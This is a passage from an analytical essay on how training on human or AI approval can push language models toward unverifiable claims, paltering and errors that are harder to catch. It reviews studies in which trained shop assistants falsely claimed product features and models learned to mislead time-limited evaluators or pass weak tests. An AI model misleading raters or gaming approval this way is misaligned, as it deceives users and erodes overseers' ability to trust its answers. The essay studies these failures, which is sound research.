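What happens next depends on whether the model can tell which of its answers are true. The formula gives every answer to every prompt its own weight. On a question that appears in training, the best policy therefore favours the true checkable answer simply because raters approve of it more. On a new question, the model has to recognise the true answer for itself. If it cannot, training can teach it only how often to use each form. The penalty then depends only on the shares of the two forms, and the same formula applies to the forms as wholes, with mean approval as the reward:

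unverifiable share = 0.3 · e^(0.712β) / (0.7 · e^(0.66β) + 0.3 · e^(0.712β))

| β | Unverifiable share, model cannot tell | Average truth advantage, model cannot tell | Unverifiable share, model can tell | Average truth advantage, model can tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.43 | 30% | 0.43 |
| 5 | 36% | 0.39 | 21% | 0.48 |
| 20 | 55% | 0.28 | 2% | 0.59 |
| 50 | 85% | 0.11 | below 0.1% | 0.60 |

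A model that cannot tell true answers from false ones ends up giving mostly unverifiable answers, and the average truth advantage falls from 0.43 to 0.11. Mean approval rises only from 0.676 to 0.704, so raters gain almost nothing by their own standards. The model is still right 60% of the time, but a rater's approval is now much weaker evidence of whether an answer is true.

If the model can tell true answers from false ones, the unverifiable share rises from 30% to 30.3% at a β of about 0.65, returns to 30% by β = 1.3, and then falls steadily. It rises at first because the effect of weak pressure depends on mean approval, which is higher for unverifiable answers. Stronger pressure favours the answers with the highest approval, which are the true checkable ones. Shapira and colleagues construct a similar case, in which one group of answers always earns a reward of 1 while the other usually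 earns nothing and occasionally earns much more. Weak pressure favours the steady group and strong pressure the erratic one. Unverifiable answers resemble the steady group because raters treat them almost alike whether they are true or false.

A large truth advantage therefore helps checkable answers in a way that their mean approval does not show. It gives training a set of very well-rated answers to select, provided the model can find them. At β = 5, a model that can distinguish true answers from false ones is right about 89% of the time, up from 60% before training. Training also shifts this model toward checkable answers, but its remaining errors are harder for raters to catch. Unverifiable answers rise from 30% of its false answers to 76%, because training removes false checkable answers much faster than false unverifiable ones.

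Real models presumably fall between these two cases, and the same model may recognise its errors on one topic and miss them on another.

### The break-even point

For a model that cannot tell which answers are true, the direction of drift depends on how often it is right. Let a be the chance that an answer is true, taken to be the same in both forms. Mean approval is 0.30 + 0.60a for checkable answers and 0.70 + 0.02a for unverifiable ones. The two are equal when

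a = (0.70 − 0.30) / (0.60 − 0.02) = 0.40 / 0.58 ≈ 69%

Training makes unverifiable answers more common only on questions where the model's chance of being right is below about 69%. This break-even point equals the extra approval that a false answer gains by being unverifiable, divided by the difference in truth advantage between verifiable and unverifiable answers. The same formula gives 92% for the approval rates in the earlier table.

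| Chance of being right | Approval lead of unverifiable answers | Unverifiable share at β = 5 | Unverifiable share at β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.226 | 57% | 98% |
| 50% | +0.110 | 43% | 79% |
| 60% | +0.052 | 36% | 55% |
| 69% | 0.000 | 30% | 30% |
| 80% | −0.064 | 24% | 11% |
| 95% | −0.151 | 17% | 2% |

Drift should therefore occur mainly on questions the model cannot answer reliably, while the same training should make it more precise on questions it usually gets right. For this to happen, the model only has to track roughly how reliable it is on a given kind of question, which is easier than tracking whether a particular answer is true. For example, it might learn that raters usually approve of its specific answers about the boiling points of common liquids but often object to its specific answers about the dates of minor battles.

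This sorting can make a model look more accurate than it has become. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, so its overall accuracy is still 60%. At β = 20, only 4% of its answers to the easier questions are unverifiable, compared with 98% of its answers to the harder ones. An auditor who scored only the checkable answers would see accuracy rise from 60% to about 88%, even though the model had learned nothing new and had mostly stopped giving checkable answers where it was likely to be wrong.

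The model's accuracy on unverifiable answers hardly affects the incentive. Their mean approval would be 0.70 if none of them were true and 0.72 if all of them were, so the break-even accuracy for checkable answers would stay between about 67% and 70%. A model could therefore become less accurate as it moved toward unverifiable answers, and the lost accuracy would barely reduce its approval.

Rater strictness, which reversed the incentive in the earlier example, matters much more. If raters approved of both true and false unverifiable answers 10 percentage points less often, the break-even point would fall to about 52%.

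### Gradual change and sudden jumps

In these calculations, the mix changes smoothly as pressure rises, but Xu (2025) argues in *The Policy Cliff* that policies can also change abruptly. Without a penalty for leaving the base policy, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring answers, and any mixture of answers tied for the top score is equally good. Xu proves that an arbitrarily small change in reward can break the tie and leave a single best answer. A policy that had split its probability evenly among m tied answers then moves (m − 1)/m of it to that answer at once, which is half for two tied answers and 90% for ten.

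Ties, or near ties, are plausible in language because many wordings serve equally well. If raters were indifferent between a precise answer and an unverifiable one, a slight change in their instructions could determine which answer an unpenalized policy always gave. Xu also shows that this sensitivity can be useful, since a small bonus for correct formatting or a small penalty for length can break a tie in favour of the behaviour a developer wants.

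The proof of a jump does not cover training with a penalty of fixed strength. Xu describes the KL penalty as a tie-breaker that favours the option closest to the base policy. Xu proves that a related technique, entropy regularization, which adds a bonus for spreading probability over several options, makes the best policy change continuously with the reward. The reweighting formula gives the same kind of continuity for the KL penalty, because each form's share depends smoothly on its lead in approval.

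The mix of answers changes smoothly with the approval lead, but it can change steeply. With two forms of answer, a change in the lead shifts each form's share by at most β/4 times that change, so at β = 50 one percentage point of approval can shift the mix by about 12 points. In the worked example, the unverifiable share at β = 50 is 30% if the two forms earn equal approval, 50% if unverifiable answers lead by 0.017, and 85% if they lead by 0.052. A developer who slightly revised the rating guidelines and compared only the finished models might well describe the result as a jump.

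Best-of-N selection responds more abruptly to small differences in reward. The model writes N answers, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar covariance result for this method, in which an answer's rank among possible answers replaces the size of its reward. If a reward model gave every answer in the example the mean score of its form, it would pick an unverifiable answer whenever at least one was available. With five candidates, this would happen 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, of the time, whether the lead was 0.052 or a thousandth of that. Variation in scores within each form would make the shift more gradual.

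Xu supports the theory with experiments on a model that handles text and images. Two training runs used the same data and differed only in a slight change to the safety reward model, one of three. The resulting models differed considerably on several safety and human-values benchmarks. Another run left out about 200 ambiguous prompts, and its results also differed a great deal. However, each version was trained only once. Xu notes that noise in training causes variation between runs, so chance may account for part of the differences.

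In an RLHF experiment by Wen and colleagues (2024), human ratings rose but correctness did not. Xu also interprets this result as a jump to a persuasive but misleading style. However, comparing a model before and after training cannot show whether it changed suddenly or gradually. Testing that would require training models at several closely spaced levels of optimization pressure, with repeated runs at each level.

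### When training falls short of the optimum

The reweighting formula describes the best policy, and real training only approximates it. Shapira and colleagues list this among the limits of their analysis, since model capacity and computing power constrain the result. The gap could matter a lot for drift, because policies with very different mixes can be almost equally good. In the example at β = 50, the best policy gives 85% unverifiable answers. By the loss formula, a policy that stayed at 30% would fall short of the best objective by only about 0.016, on a scale where approval runs from 0 to 1. Training that stops slightly early could therefore produce much less drift than predicted.

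Ordinary training also does not follow the path that exact reweighting would take as β rises. On that path, each answer's probability would grow or shrink at a rate proportional to the difference between its reward and the average, a rule that evolutionary game theorists call the replicator equation. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that standard gradient training follows a distorted version of this rule. Without a penalty, it still concentrates on the best-rewarded options, but it does not preserve the proportions among equally good ones. The mix of answer forms could therefore change even where raters have no preference between them.

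A change in the mix can thus come from the objective or from imperfect training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes this distinction for the diversity of a model's answers. Under suitable conditions, more data may remove the part that comes from estimation and optimization, but the part that comes from the objective can remain. The same is true of drift. If raters prefer unverifiable answers on some questions, better training will bring the model closer to a policy that gives more of them.

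The KL penalty does not remove the incentive to drift because, as *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues, maximizing average reward itself pushes a policy toward a few outcomes. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses a penalty that measures the divergence in the opposite direction and so punishes a policy more heavily for abandoning the base policy's behavior. Even with this penalty, one strategy takes nearly all of the probability once its lead in reward is large enough relative to the penalty. In the worked example at β = 50, this reversed penalty would lower the unverifiable share from 85% to about 77%.

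Repeated rounds of training can also weaken the penalty. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), which concerns a different family of generative models, notes that repeatedly updating the reference policy can accumulate the effect of the reward. In the reweighting formula, the exponents add up if each round starts from the previous round's result and penalizes distance only from there. Ten rounds at β = 5 with the same rewards produce the same policy as one round at β = 50. In the example, the unverifiable share would reach 36% after one round and 85% after ten, even though each round on its own would look cautious. Collecting new comparisons between rounds could strengthen or reverse the effect, depending on how raters responded to the changed mix.

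### What the reward model learns

The worked example uses approval as the reward, which suits a reward model that predicts the chance of a thumbs-up. A Bradley–Terry reward model instead learns scores on a log-odds scale, where going from 70% to 90% approval is a bigger step than going from 50% to 70%. This change of scale is enough to reverse the example's result.

Suppose each approval rate is an answer's chance of beating a fixed alternative. On the log-odds scale, true checkable answers score 2.20 and false ones −0.85, while true and false unverifiable answers score 0.94 and 0.85. If 60% of answers are true, the mean score is 0.98 for checkable answers and 0.91 for unverifiable ones. Training would then favour checkable answers, even though unverifiable answers win more of their comparisons. The break-even accuracy falls from 69% to about 57%. Shapira and colleagues prove in general that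 a kind of answer can win most of its comparisons and still have the lower average reward.

The reversal happens only if the reward model can tell true checkable answers from false ones. If it can't, it has to give every checkable answer the same score, 0.66, which corresponds to their overall win rate of 66%. Unverifiable answers, with a win rate of 71.2%, score 0.91, so they are ahead again and the break-even accuracy returns to 69%. When the model being trained is right between 57% and 69% of the time, the direction of drift in this example therefore depends on how well the reward model distinguishes true checkable answers from false ones. Raters who catch errors fully protect checkable answers only if the reward model learns to detect the same kinds of error.

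A reward model can also misrepresent preferences that do not fit any single set of scores. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four answers. Human comparisons, averaged on the log-odds scale, favour one pair, but the best-fitting reward model scores the other pair higher. To predict drift, a developer therefore has to examine the reward model's scores as well as the raters' choices.

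More comparisons make a reward model more accurate, though with diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* tested learned rewards against a "gold" reward standing in for the real target. The largest improvement in gold reward grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, for both best-of-N selection and exponential reweighting. Accuracy here means agreement with the target, which in RLHF is human preference. If raters approve of unverifiable answers more readily, a more accurate reward model will reproduce that preference more faithfully.

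### Prompts the model does not choose

The reweighting formula applies to one prompt at a time. To find the overall change in the mix of answers, a researcher calculates the change on each prompt and averages over a set of prompts that training doesn't alter. A correlation in pooled data can therefore suggest the opposite of the change that training would produce. Suppose hard questions get more unverifiable answers and also get lower ratings whatever the model says. Unverifiable answers could then look unpopular across the whole dataset even if raters preferred them on every question, in which case training would make them more common. Comparing answers to the same prompt avoids this mistake.

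The theorem holds the prompts constant, so it does not cover movement from one question to another. Shapira and colleagues allow a prompt to include the earlier turns of a dialogue, but they treat those turns as given. The covariance for a single prompt therefore does not measure what a policy could gain by steering a longer conversation.

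## Claims that raters cannot check

The worked example used invented approval rates for unverifiable answers. Two experiments came closer to real conditions, each training models against a judge who could not see the facts that would reveal an error, or who checked only a few of them. In both, approval rose much faster than accuracy, though a later re-examination disputes one of the results.

### Verifiability depends on the rater

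A claim is verifiable for a rater who could settle it with the time, knowledge and sources available when giving the rating. A pharmacist may spot a wrong dose at a glance, and a layperson with a reference book may find it in five minutes, but a layperson with thirty seconds and no book has to guess. Some claims are also unverifiable when rated because they concern events that have not happened yet.

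Some claims are impossible to check. Suppose a model's answer includes the claim that a patient who recovered after taking a drug would have recovered without it. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, even though the claim reads like an ordinary medical statement. Trials can show how often similar patients recover untreated, but this only makes the claim more or less likely.

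Other claims can be checked, but not by the rater. For example, a model may assert that a program gives the right output for every valid input. An expert with enough time might prove this or find a counterexample, but a rater with ten minutes can only try the program on a few inputs. This case is hard because a few successful runs feel like a proper check, so the rater may not notice that the claim could still be false.

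Raters judge forecasts before the outcome is known. If a model gives a 70% chance that a central bank will raise interest rates next month, even the bank's decision won't show whether 70% was the right figure, since either outcome is compatible with it. Someone would have to collect many events that the model gave a 70% chance and see whether about 70% of them happened.

Raters may be unable to check a claim for different reasons. When a shop's assistant tells a customer that a microwave has a certain button, the shop can check immediately, but the customer has to wait for delivery. More time or expertise would help a rater check a program, but neither would settle what would have happened if a patient had been treated differently. For claims like this last one, researchers can't measure the truth advantage, because they don't know which answers are true. Experiments on unverifiable claims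 therefore have to use facts that the researchers know and the judge does not.

### Why approval then depends on plausibility

If a rater has no evidence about whether an answer is true beyond the answer itself, the rater can judge it only by how it reads. True answers can then win more approval than false ones only if the two read differently. If a model writes both in the same confident style, true answers have no persuasive advantage, however careful the rater is.

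Usually raters can check a little. Let c be the chance that a rater finds the error in a false answer and rejects it. Suppose raters approve a share s of the answers in which they find no error, whether those answers are true or false. If a is the share of answers that are true, then

truth advantage = s · c

mean approval = s · (1 − (1 − a) · c)

In the first invented example, raters approved 80% of true checkable answers and 50% of false ones, which corresponds to finding 37.5% of the errors. They approved 78% of true unverifiable answers and 74% of false ones, which corresponds to finding about 5%. When raters find fewer errors, the truth advantage falls and mean approval rises, unless the model is always right. So Premise 3 holds unless raters mark unverifiable answers down enough.

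A careful rater would give lower scores to claims they cannot check, but this may not remove the incentive to make them. Suppose a rater knows how often the model is right on each kind of question and is well calibrated, so that 60% of the claims they consider 60% likely are true. If they score each answer by their confidence in it, the average score for checkable answers equals the share that are true, and the same holds for uncheckable answers. A model that is equally accurate in both forms then gains nothing on average by making claims that raters cannot check.

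The result changes if the same rater has to mark each answer as right or wrong. When the model is right 60% of the time, the rater accepts every unverifiable answer, because each is more likely true than false, but accepts only the 60% of fully checkable answers that are true. When the model is right 40% of the time, the rater rejects every unverifiable answer. Right-or-wrong verdicts can therefore reward unverifiable answers even when the rater reasons perfectly, as long as the model is right more than half the time.

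The problem also arises when raters see only part of what an assistant did. If an assistant reports that it has backed up a user's files, the user may see the report but not the backup. Theoretical work by Lang and colleagues, *When Your AI Deceives You* (2024), suggested that RLHF could teach a model to deceive people who cannot fully observe its actions. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, cite this result and extend the concern to advice whose consequences lie in the future. In their formal model, a user who has just finished a conversation predicts its value as

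predicted value = Σ b(s | z) · U(s, z)

Here z is the user's state of mind after the conversation, b(s | z) is the probability the user assigns to each possible state of the world s, and U(s, z) is how well the user would fare in that state, given what they will do next. An assistant can raise the predicted value either by leading the user to a better choice or by making the user more optimistic about a bad one.

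Suppose a purchase is worth 1 if a product has the feature a customer needs and −1 if it does not. A customer who thinks the two equally likely predicts a value of 0. If the assistant's assurance raises their confidence to 90%, the predicted value rises to 0.8, although the product has not changed. A customer who could read the product sheet would be harder to reassure.

### Training a shop assistant on a customer's first impression

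*RLHS* tested this concern by training chatbots to advise simulated customers. The same group (Liang, Hu and colleagues) later examined the resulting models in *Machine Bullshit* (2025). The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" to mean speech made without caring whether it is true.

The models were Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, two small open models from Meta. In the shopping task, each helped a customer choose among three products. The chatbot had a table of eight features for each product, some marked as not specified, while the customer typically had only the prices. A third model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It chose a product or declined to buy, then picked the better of two conversations without being told whether the product met the customer's requirement. For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 such preferences for training and 1,000 for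 validation.

Although both papers call the method RLHF, all of this feedback came from another model, which had no access to the facts. The experiment therefore shows the effect of training on that model's judgments. Human customers might be more suspicious or pleased by different things.

#### Three test sets and four labels

Liang and colleagues used three sets of prompts to compare the models before and after training. *Marketplace* has 1,200 shopping scenarios of the kind just described. *BullshitEval* has 2,400 scenarios for 100 assistant roles, such as a car salesperson or a financial adviser. Each role comes in four versions: the prompt describes a strength of the product, describes a weakness, leaves an important feature unspecified or gives no context. A user then asks one of six standard questions, such as whether the assistant recommends the product. *Political Neutrality* has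 prompts about human rights, political opinions and conspiracy theories.

Another language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, labelled each answer for four kinds of misleading language. An answer could receive several labels at once.

| Label | What the labeller looked for | Increase on Marketplace | Increase on BullshitEval | Increase on Political Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified claim | Confident assertion without evidence | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |
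| Paltering | True statements that mislead by leaving something out | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent language with no substance | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |

On *Marketplace*, the share of answers that received the top satisfaction rating also rose, by 48% to more than 80%. Liang and colleagues report all these increases as percentages, but they probably mean percentage points, because their charts plot the share of responses with each label. They do not give the starting shares needed to confirm this.

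The much smaller increases outside shopping may reflect what the models were trained on. *RLHS* used models trained only on shopping conversations to test how far the effects generalised. If *Machine Bullshit* used the same models, as seems likely, its other two test sets measured how far a habit learned in shopping conversations carried over to other subjects. They would then be weak evidence of what training on those subjects would do.

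The labels are also uncertain. To check them, the researchers asked 1,200 people to judge answers to 30 *BullshitEval* scenarios, with ten people for each combination of scenario and label. They agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.18 for unverified claims and empty rhetoric, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words. The labelling model matched the majority verdict 90% of the time for unverified claims, 83% for weasel words and 70% for empty rhetoric and paltering. It always matched the majority when at least 80% of the people agreed.

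In a second study, 300 people saw the labelling model's reasoning before saying whether they agreed, and most did. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning probably influenced the participants. Both studies covered only *BullshitEval*, so neither checked the labels behind the largest increases. People in the first study saw the conversation but not the hidden facts, which makes paltering especially hard to judge because it depends on what the speaker left out.

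#### When the product was good, bad or unknown

Another test on *Marketplace* avoids most of these difficulties because it compared the assistant's claims with a known fact. For each of the 1,200 scenarios, Liang and colleagues made three versions of the assistant's table. One listed the cheapest product as having the feature the customer wanted, one showed that the product lacked it, and one left it unspecified. A language model then recorded whether the assistant said that the product had the feature, that it lacked the feature, or that this was uncertain.

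| What the assistant's table showed | Llama-3-8b said the product had the feature (before → after) | Llama-2-7b said the product had the feature (before → after) |
|---|---|---|
| Product had the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 76.5% → 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 22.3% → 79.1% |
| Product lacked the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 18.8% → 70.9% |

A claim in the middle row is unsupported but could be true, because the product might have the feature. The claims in the bottom row are false.

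The three versions were equally common, so these figures also show how much a customer could learn from a positive claim. Before training, the assistant's own information supported 73% of Llama-3-8b's positive claims. After training, it supported only 39%, barely more than the 33% expected from a model that always claimed the feature. For Llama-2-7b, the share fell from 65% to 39%.

Positive claims also became more common where they were true, as one would expect from a judge that responded to the claim without knowing the facts. According to the reweighting formula, if the reward depends only on what the customer sees, training should multiply the odds of a positive claim by a similar factor whatever the table shows. For Llama-3-8b, the odds rose about 6-fold when the product had the feature, 21-fold when the table left it unspecified and 16-fold when the product lacked it. All three increases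 are large, but they differ, so the prediction holds only approximately. The trained model still made positive claims more often when they were true, and much of that remaining difference may have come from the base policy.

In the earlier worked example, a model that could recognise its true answers moved toward checkable answers because raters rewarded those most. Here the model usually had the fact in its prompt, but this did little to protect the customer, since knowing which answer is true helps only if the judge rewards true answers more.

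To measure the gap between what a model claims and what it believes, Liang and colleagues defined a "Bullshit Index":

BI = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability the model gives a statement when asked about it directly and whether the model asserts that statement to the customer. An index of 0 means the model's claims perfectly follow its beliefs or systematically reverse them, and an index near 1 means the two are unrelated. The index rose from 0.38 to 0.67, so the strength of the correlation fell from about 0.62 to 0.34. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models still had the right information but no longer reported it reliably. They caution that the probability of a one-word answer may not capture everything a model represents about a question.

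In one of their examples, a customer needed a microwave with a quick-start button. The product table listed the button for two of the three microwaves and left it unspecified for the cheapest. Before training, the model recommended one of the two and said the information for the cheapest was unclear. After training, it told the customer that all three had the button and recommended the cheapest.

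#### Which statements did the most harm

Some misleading language may annoy customers without changing what they buy. Liang and colleagues therefore estimated how each label was associated with the value of the customer's final decision. They scored a purchase as −1 if the product did not meet the requirement and up to 1 if it did, and they scored not buying as 0.

Before training, paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 and unverified claims with a loss of 0.58, a difference that was not significant. After training, the loss for paltering grew to 0.89, while the loss for unverified claims stayed about the same at 0.53. Weasel words went from a small loss to no significant effect, and empty rhetoric had no significant effect at either point. The model had become both more likely to palter and more damaging when it did. Paltering misleads through true statements, which could also mislead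 on their own in the conspiracy experiments, so a fact-checker who looked only for false sentences would miss it.

These are associations, and the labels overlap. A customer who asks about a feature that none of the products has may hear more paltering and also be more likely to buy something unsuitable. Comparing answers within the same scenario would control for this.

*RLHS* used no feedback from people in training, but it also tested the trained models on people, who chatted with an assistant using prepared replies. They rated the assistant trained on first impressions at 3.74 out of 5 right after the conversation. Once they learned whether the product met their requirement, the average fell to 2.65, and 64% regretted their decision. These ratings show that people can approve of advice they would reject if they knew the facts. No group used the untrained model, so the study can't show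 how much of this approval came from training.

Liang and colleagues also tested several commercial models with different prompts. GPT-4o-mini produced more empty rhetoric and paltering when asked to reason step by step, and all four labels became more common when models faced a conflict between the user's interests and a company's. In political conversations, weasel words were the most common label. The researchers had no versions of these models from before approval training, so they could not tell what that training contributed.

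### Evaluators with three to ten minutes

In the shopping task, the judge could not see the relevant fact. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied human evaluators on two tasks with known correct answers. These evaluators could in principle check an answer but had little time.

In the reading task, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and a question with two possible answers, and had to choose one answer and argue for it. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, using the passage, the question and the argument. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. Evaluators had ten minutes to judge the program, and could run it and write their own tests. The researchers recruited 35 people for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and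 10 students with Python experience for the programming task. They paid evaluators more for correct judgments.

Wen and colleagues used the evaluators' ratings only to measure the results. During training, the reward came from automatic substitutes. For reading, they trained one model against a reward model fitted to human judgments of similar arguments, and another against a general reward model fitted to preferences from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, people in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

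Approval rose in all three settings, while the share of correct answers barely changed.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgments (before → after) | False positive rate (before → after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

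The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators marked as right. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in their abstract are percentage points.

These results also allow a rough estimate of the truth advantage in the reading task. If the model is right about half of the time, the formula for judges' accuracy implies that the truth advantage falls from 18 points to 4 after training with the general reward model, and from 14 points to −17 with the task-specific one. After training with the task-specific model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

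#### How the errors became harder to find

Before training, the reading model often undermined its own wrong answers by contradicting itself, inventing irrelevant evidence or making obvious mistakes in reasoning. After training, its arguments were more consistent, its invented evidence more convincing and its fallacies more subtle. It also quoted real passages selectively. In one case, the trained model invented statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

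Training changed the wrong programs in a similar way. The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained model's could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex logic. Evaluators who could not follow the code had to rely on tests, which the programs had become better at passing.

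Wen and colleagues ruled out reduced effort by evaluators as an explanation for the rise in wrong judgments. Evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Nor did the rise come from a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators did worse in each setting. When the researchers rewarded correctness directly, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward matters more than reinforcement learning itself.

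### The re-examination

Wen and colleagues described their method as a standard RLHF pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* After inspecting the code and rerunning part of the experiment, they argue that major bugs may explain much of the result.

Their main objection is that neither the reading model nor its reward model had enough information. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could judge how an argument sounded but not compare it with the story. The reading model saw only the beginning of each passage. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether these openings contained enough to settle the question, it judged that they did not in 86–89% of the examples. A model with so little of the passage usually can't learn to be right more often, and can earn more reward only by arguing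 better. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models each settled on one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time.

In the programming task, the experiment's software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense programs, which would be another explanation for why the programs became hard to read. They did not test this, but they would be somewhat surprised if such problems accounted for most of the effect in programming.

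#### The corrected experiment

Chandna and colleagues corrected one setting, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both the model and the reward model the full story, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read longer texts. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer and gave the reward model more detailed instructions. The reward again rose during training, but accuracy also rose, from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

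Chandna and colleagues then shortened the story for the model again and withheld it from the reward model, but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the story therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, while the newer model or the new prompts must explain why accuracy stopped falling. They did not test those two changes separately, in part because each run needed eight high-end processors for about three days.

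They counted a run as reward hacking only if the reward rose and accuracy fell. By that standard, the run with shortened stories was a success. But Wen and colleagues had claimed that approval rises without a matching gain in correctness, and a run where the reward rose while accuracy stayed near chance would fit their claim.

The corrected experiment also had no human evaluators. It shows that a model can become much more accurate when it and its reward model have the relevant text, but not whether the remaining errors became more convincing. Accuracy could improve while the remaining errors become more convincing, as happened in the earlier worked example.

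#### The reply and what remains in dispute

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. They consider the risk plausible, especially for future models, but doubt that the original experiment shows how strong the effect is in a normal pipeline with paid annotators. They think flaws in the experiment's setup probably inflated the reported effects.

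In their reply, Wen and colleagues wrote that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model. They argued that real raters can't check a long article in a short time, and that earlier debate experiments also used judges who had not read the text. They added that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that they never instructed the model to deceive or rewarded it for deceiving. They acknowledged that people may disagree about where to draw the line between intended and unintended deception.

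The defence is more convincing for the reward model than for the reading model. A judge without the source is in the same position as a rater who faces an unverifiable claim, as many real raters do. But the debate experiments gave judges verified quotations and often an opposing debater, and this reward model had neither. It also lacked the passage, which the evaluators had when they later judged the answers.

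Shortening the passage for the reading model is harder to defend as a simulation of weak human judgment, because it prevented the model from finding the right answer regardless of what the judge could see. Real models do face questions they can't answer, so the situation is not unrealistic in itself. But the original result is best read as evidence about those questions, and it doesn't show how a model would behave when it could find the answer by reading the text.

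### A new form of answer or a more convincing error

The reading experiment mostly shows errors becoming more convincing, not drift. Before and after training, the model had to choose one of two answers and argue for it, so it could not give a vaguer answer or decline to answer. It might have moved from weak arguments to arguments full of quotations, which would count as drift if researchers sorted arguments that way. However, Wen and colleagues did not count how often it used each type.

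The programs give somewhat better evidence of drift, because the researchers measured their structure. After training, wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complex logic, so hard-to-inspect code had become more common. It is less clear that approval caused this, because the reward came from two automated tests that did not measure readability, and the length limit may have favoured compact code.

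The shopping experiment directly measured a shift from admitting uncertainty to making confident claims. When the table left a feature unspecified, Llama-3-8b admitted the uncertainty 62% of the time before training and 10% afterwards. This shift made its answers much less useful to the customer.

The label "unverified claim" marks an assertion without support, and someone with the product sheet could easily check many such assertions. But the customer could not check any statement about a hidden feature, whether the assistant confirmed the feature, denied it or said that the information was missing. This was true both before and after training, so the model did not switch from checkable answers to unverifiable ones, and the experiment can't show what would have happened if the model had been able to choose between the two.

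The two kinds of unsupported claim also changed in opposite directions. When the table did not specify the feature, Llama-3-8b's claims that the product had it rose from 21% to 85%, while its claims that the product lacked it fell from 17% to 6%. Llama-2-7b showed the same pattern. The customer could check neither claim, so the inability to check can't alone explain why one became more common and the other less. The positive claim was good news about the cheapest product, and the simulated customer apparently rewarded good news. Because the customer couldn't check the claim, it couldn't penalize the model when the claim was false.

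Predicting which unverifiable claims will spread requires knowing what raters like to hear as well as what they can't check. When raters can't check a claim, a model may reassure them without evidence if they prefer reassurance, or give unfounded warnings if they prefer caution.

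## Vague answers, hedged answers and answers dense with detail

In the shopping experiment, training made the assistant far less likely to admit uncertainty and more likely to make firm claims. But it also used more weasel words, which make claims less firm. Training on approval might therefore favour vague answers that nobody can prove wrong, confident answers that sound complete, or answers with more facts than anyone has time to check.

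### One forecast in several wordings

Suppose a user asks in March whether a new bridge will open to traffic before 1 June. A model that thinks this is likely could say yes, and would be wrong if the bridge were still closed on 1 June. It could also answer in these ways.

| Wording | Answer | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | "The bridge could open in the coming months, although delays are possible." | Almost nothing. An opening in May fits, and so does a delay until autumn. |
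| Calibrated hedge | "There is a 70% chance that it will open before 1 June." | A long run of 70% forecasts in which far more or far fewer than 70% of the events happen. |
| Refusal | "I can't predict when the bridge will open." | No fact about the opening date. Evidence that the model had enough information for a good forecast would count against the refusal itself. |
| Ambiguous | "The bridge will be open by the start of summer." | An opening on 10 June, if summer starts on 1 June. If summer starts at the solstice, the same opening makes the answer true. |

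The vague answer has one meaning that fits many outcomes, while the ambiguous answer has two precise meanings. A user can resolve the ambiguity by asking which date the model meant.

Anyone can score the 70% forecast once the outcome is known, but the vague answer can't be scored because it contains no number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The 70% forecast gets a penalty of 0.09 if the bridge opens in time and 0.49 if it doesn't. A 90% forecast would get 0.01 or 0.81.

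Hedges such as "I think" and "probably" don't give an exact probability, but they are still informative if the model uses them more often when it is wrong. A model's internal confidence can also be accurate without showing in its answers. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) gives the example of a model that is 70% confident in each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 of them right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but if it states all 50 answers without hedging, the user has no warning that 15 are wrong.

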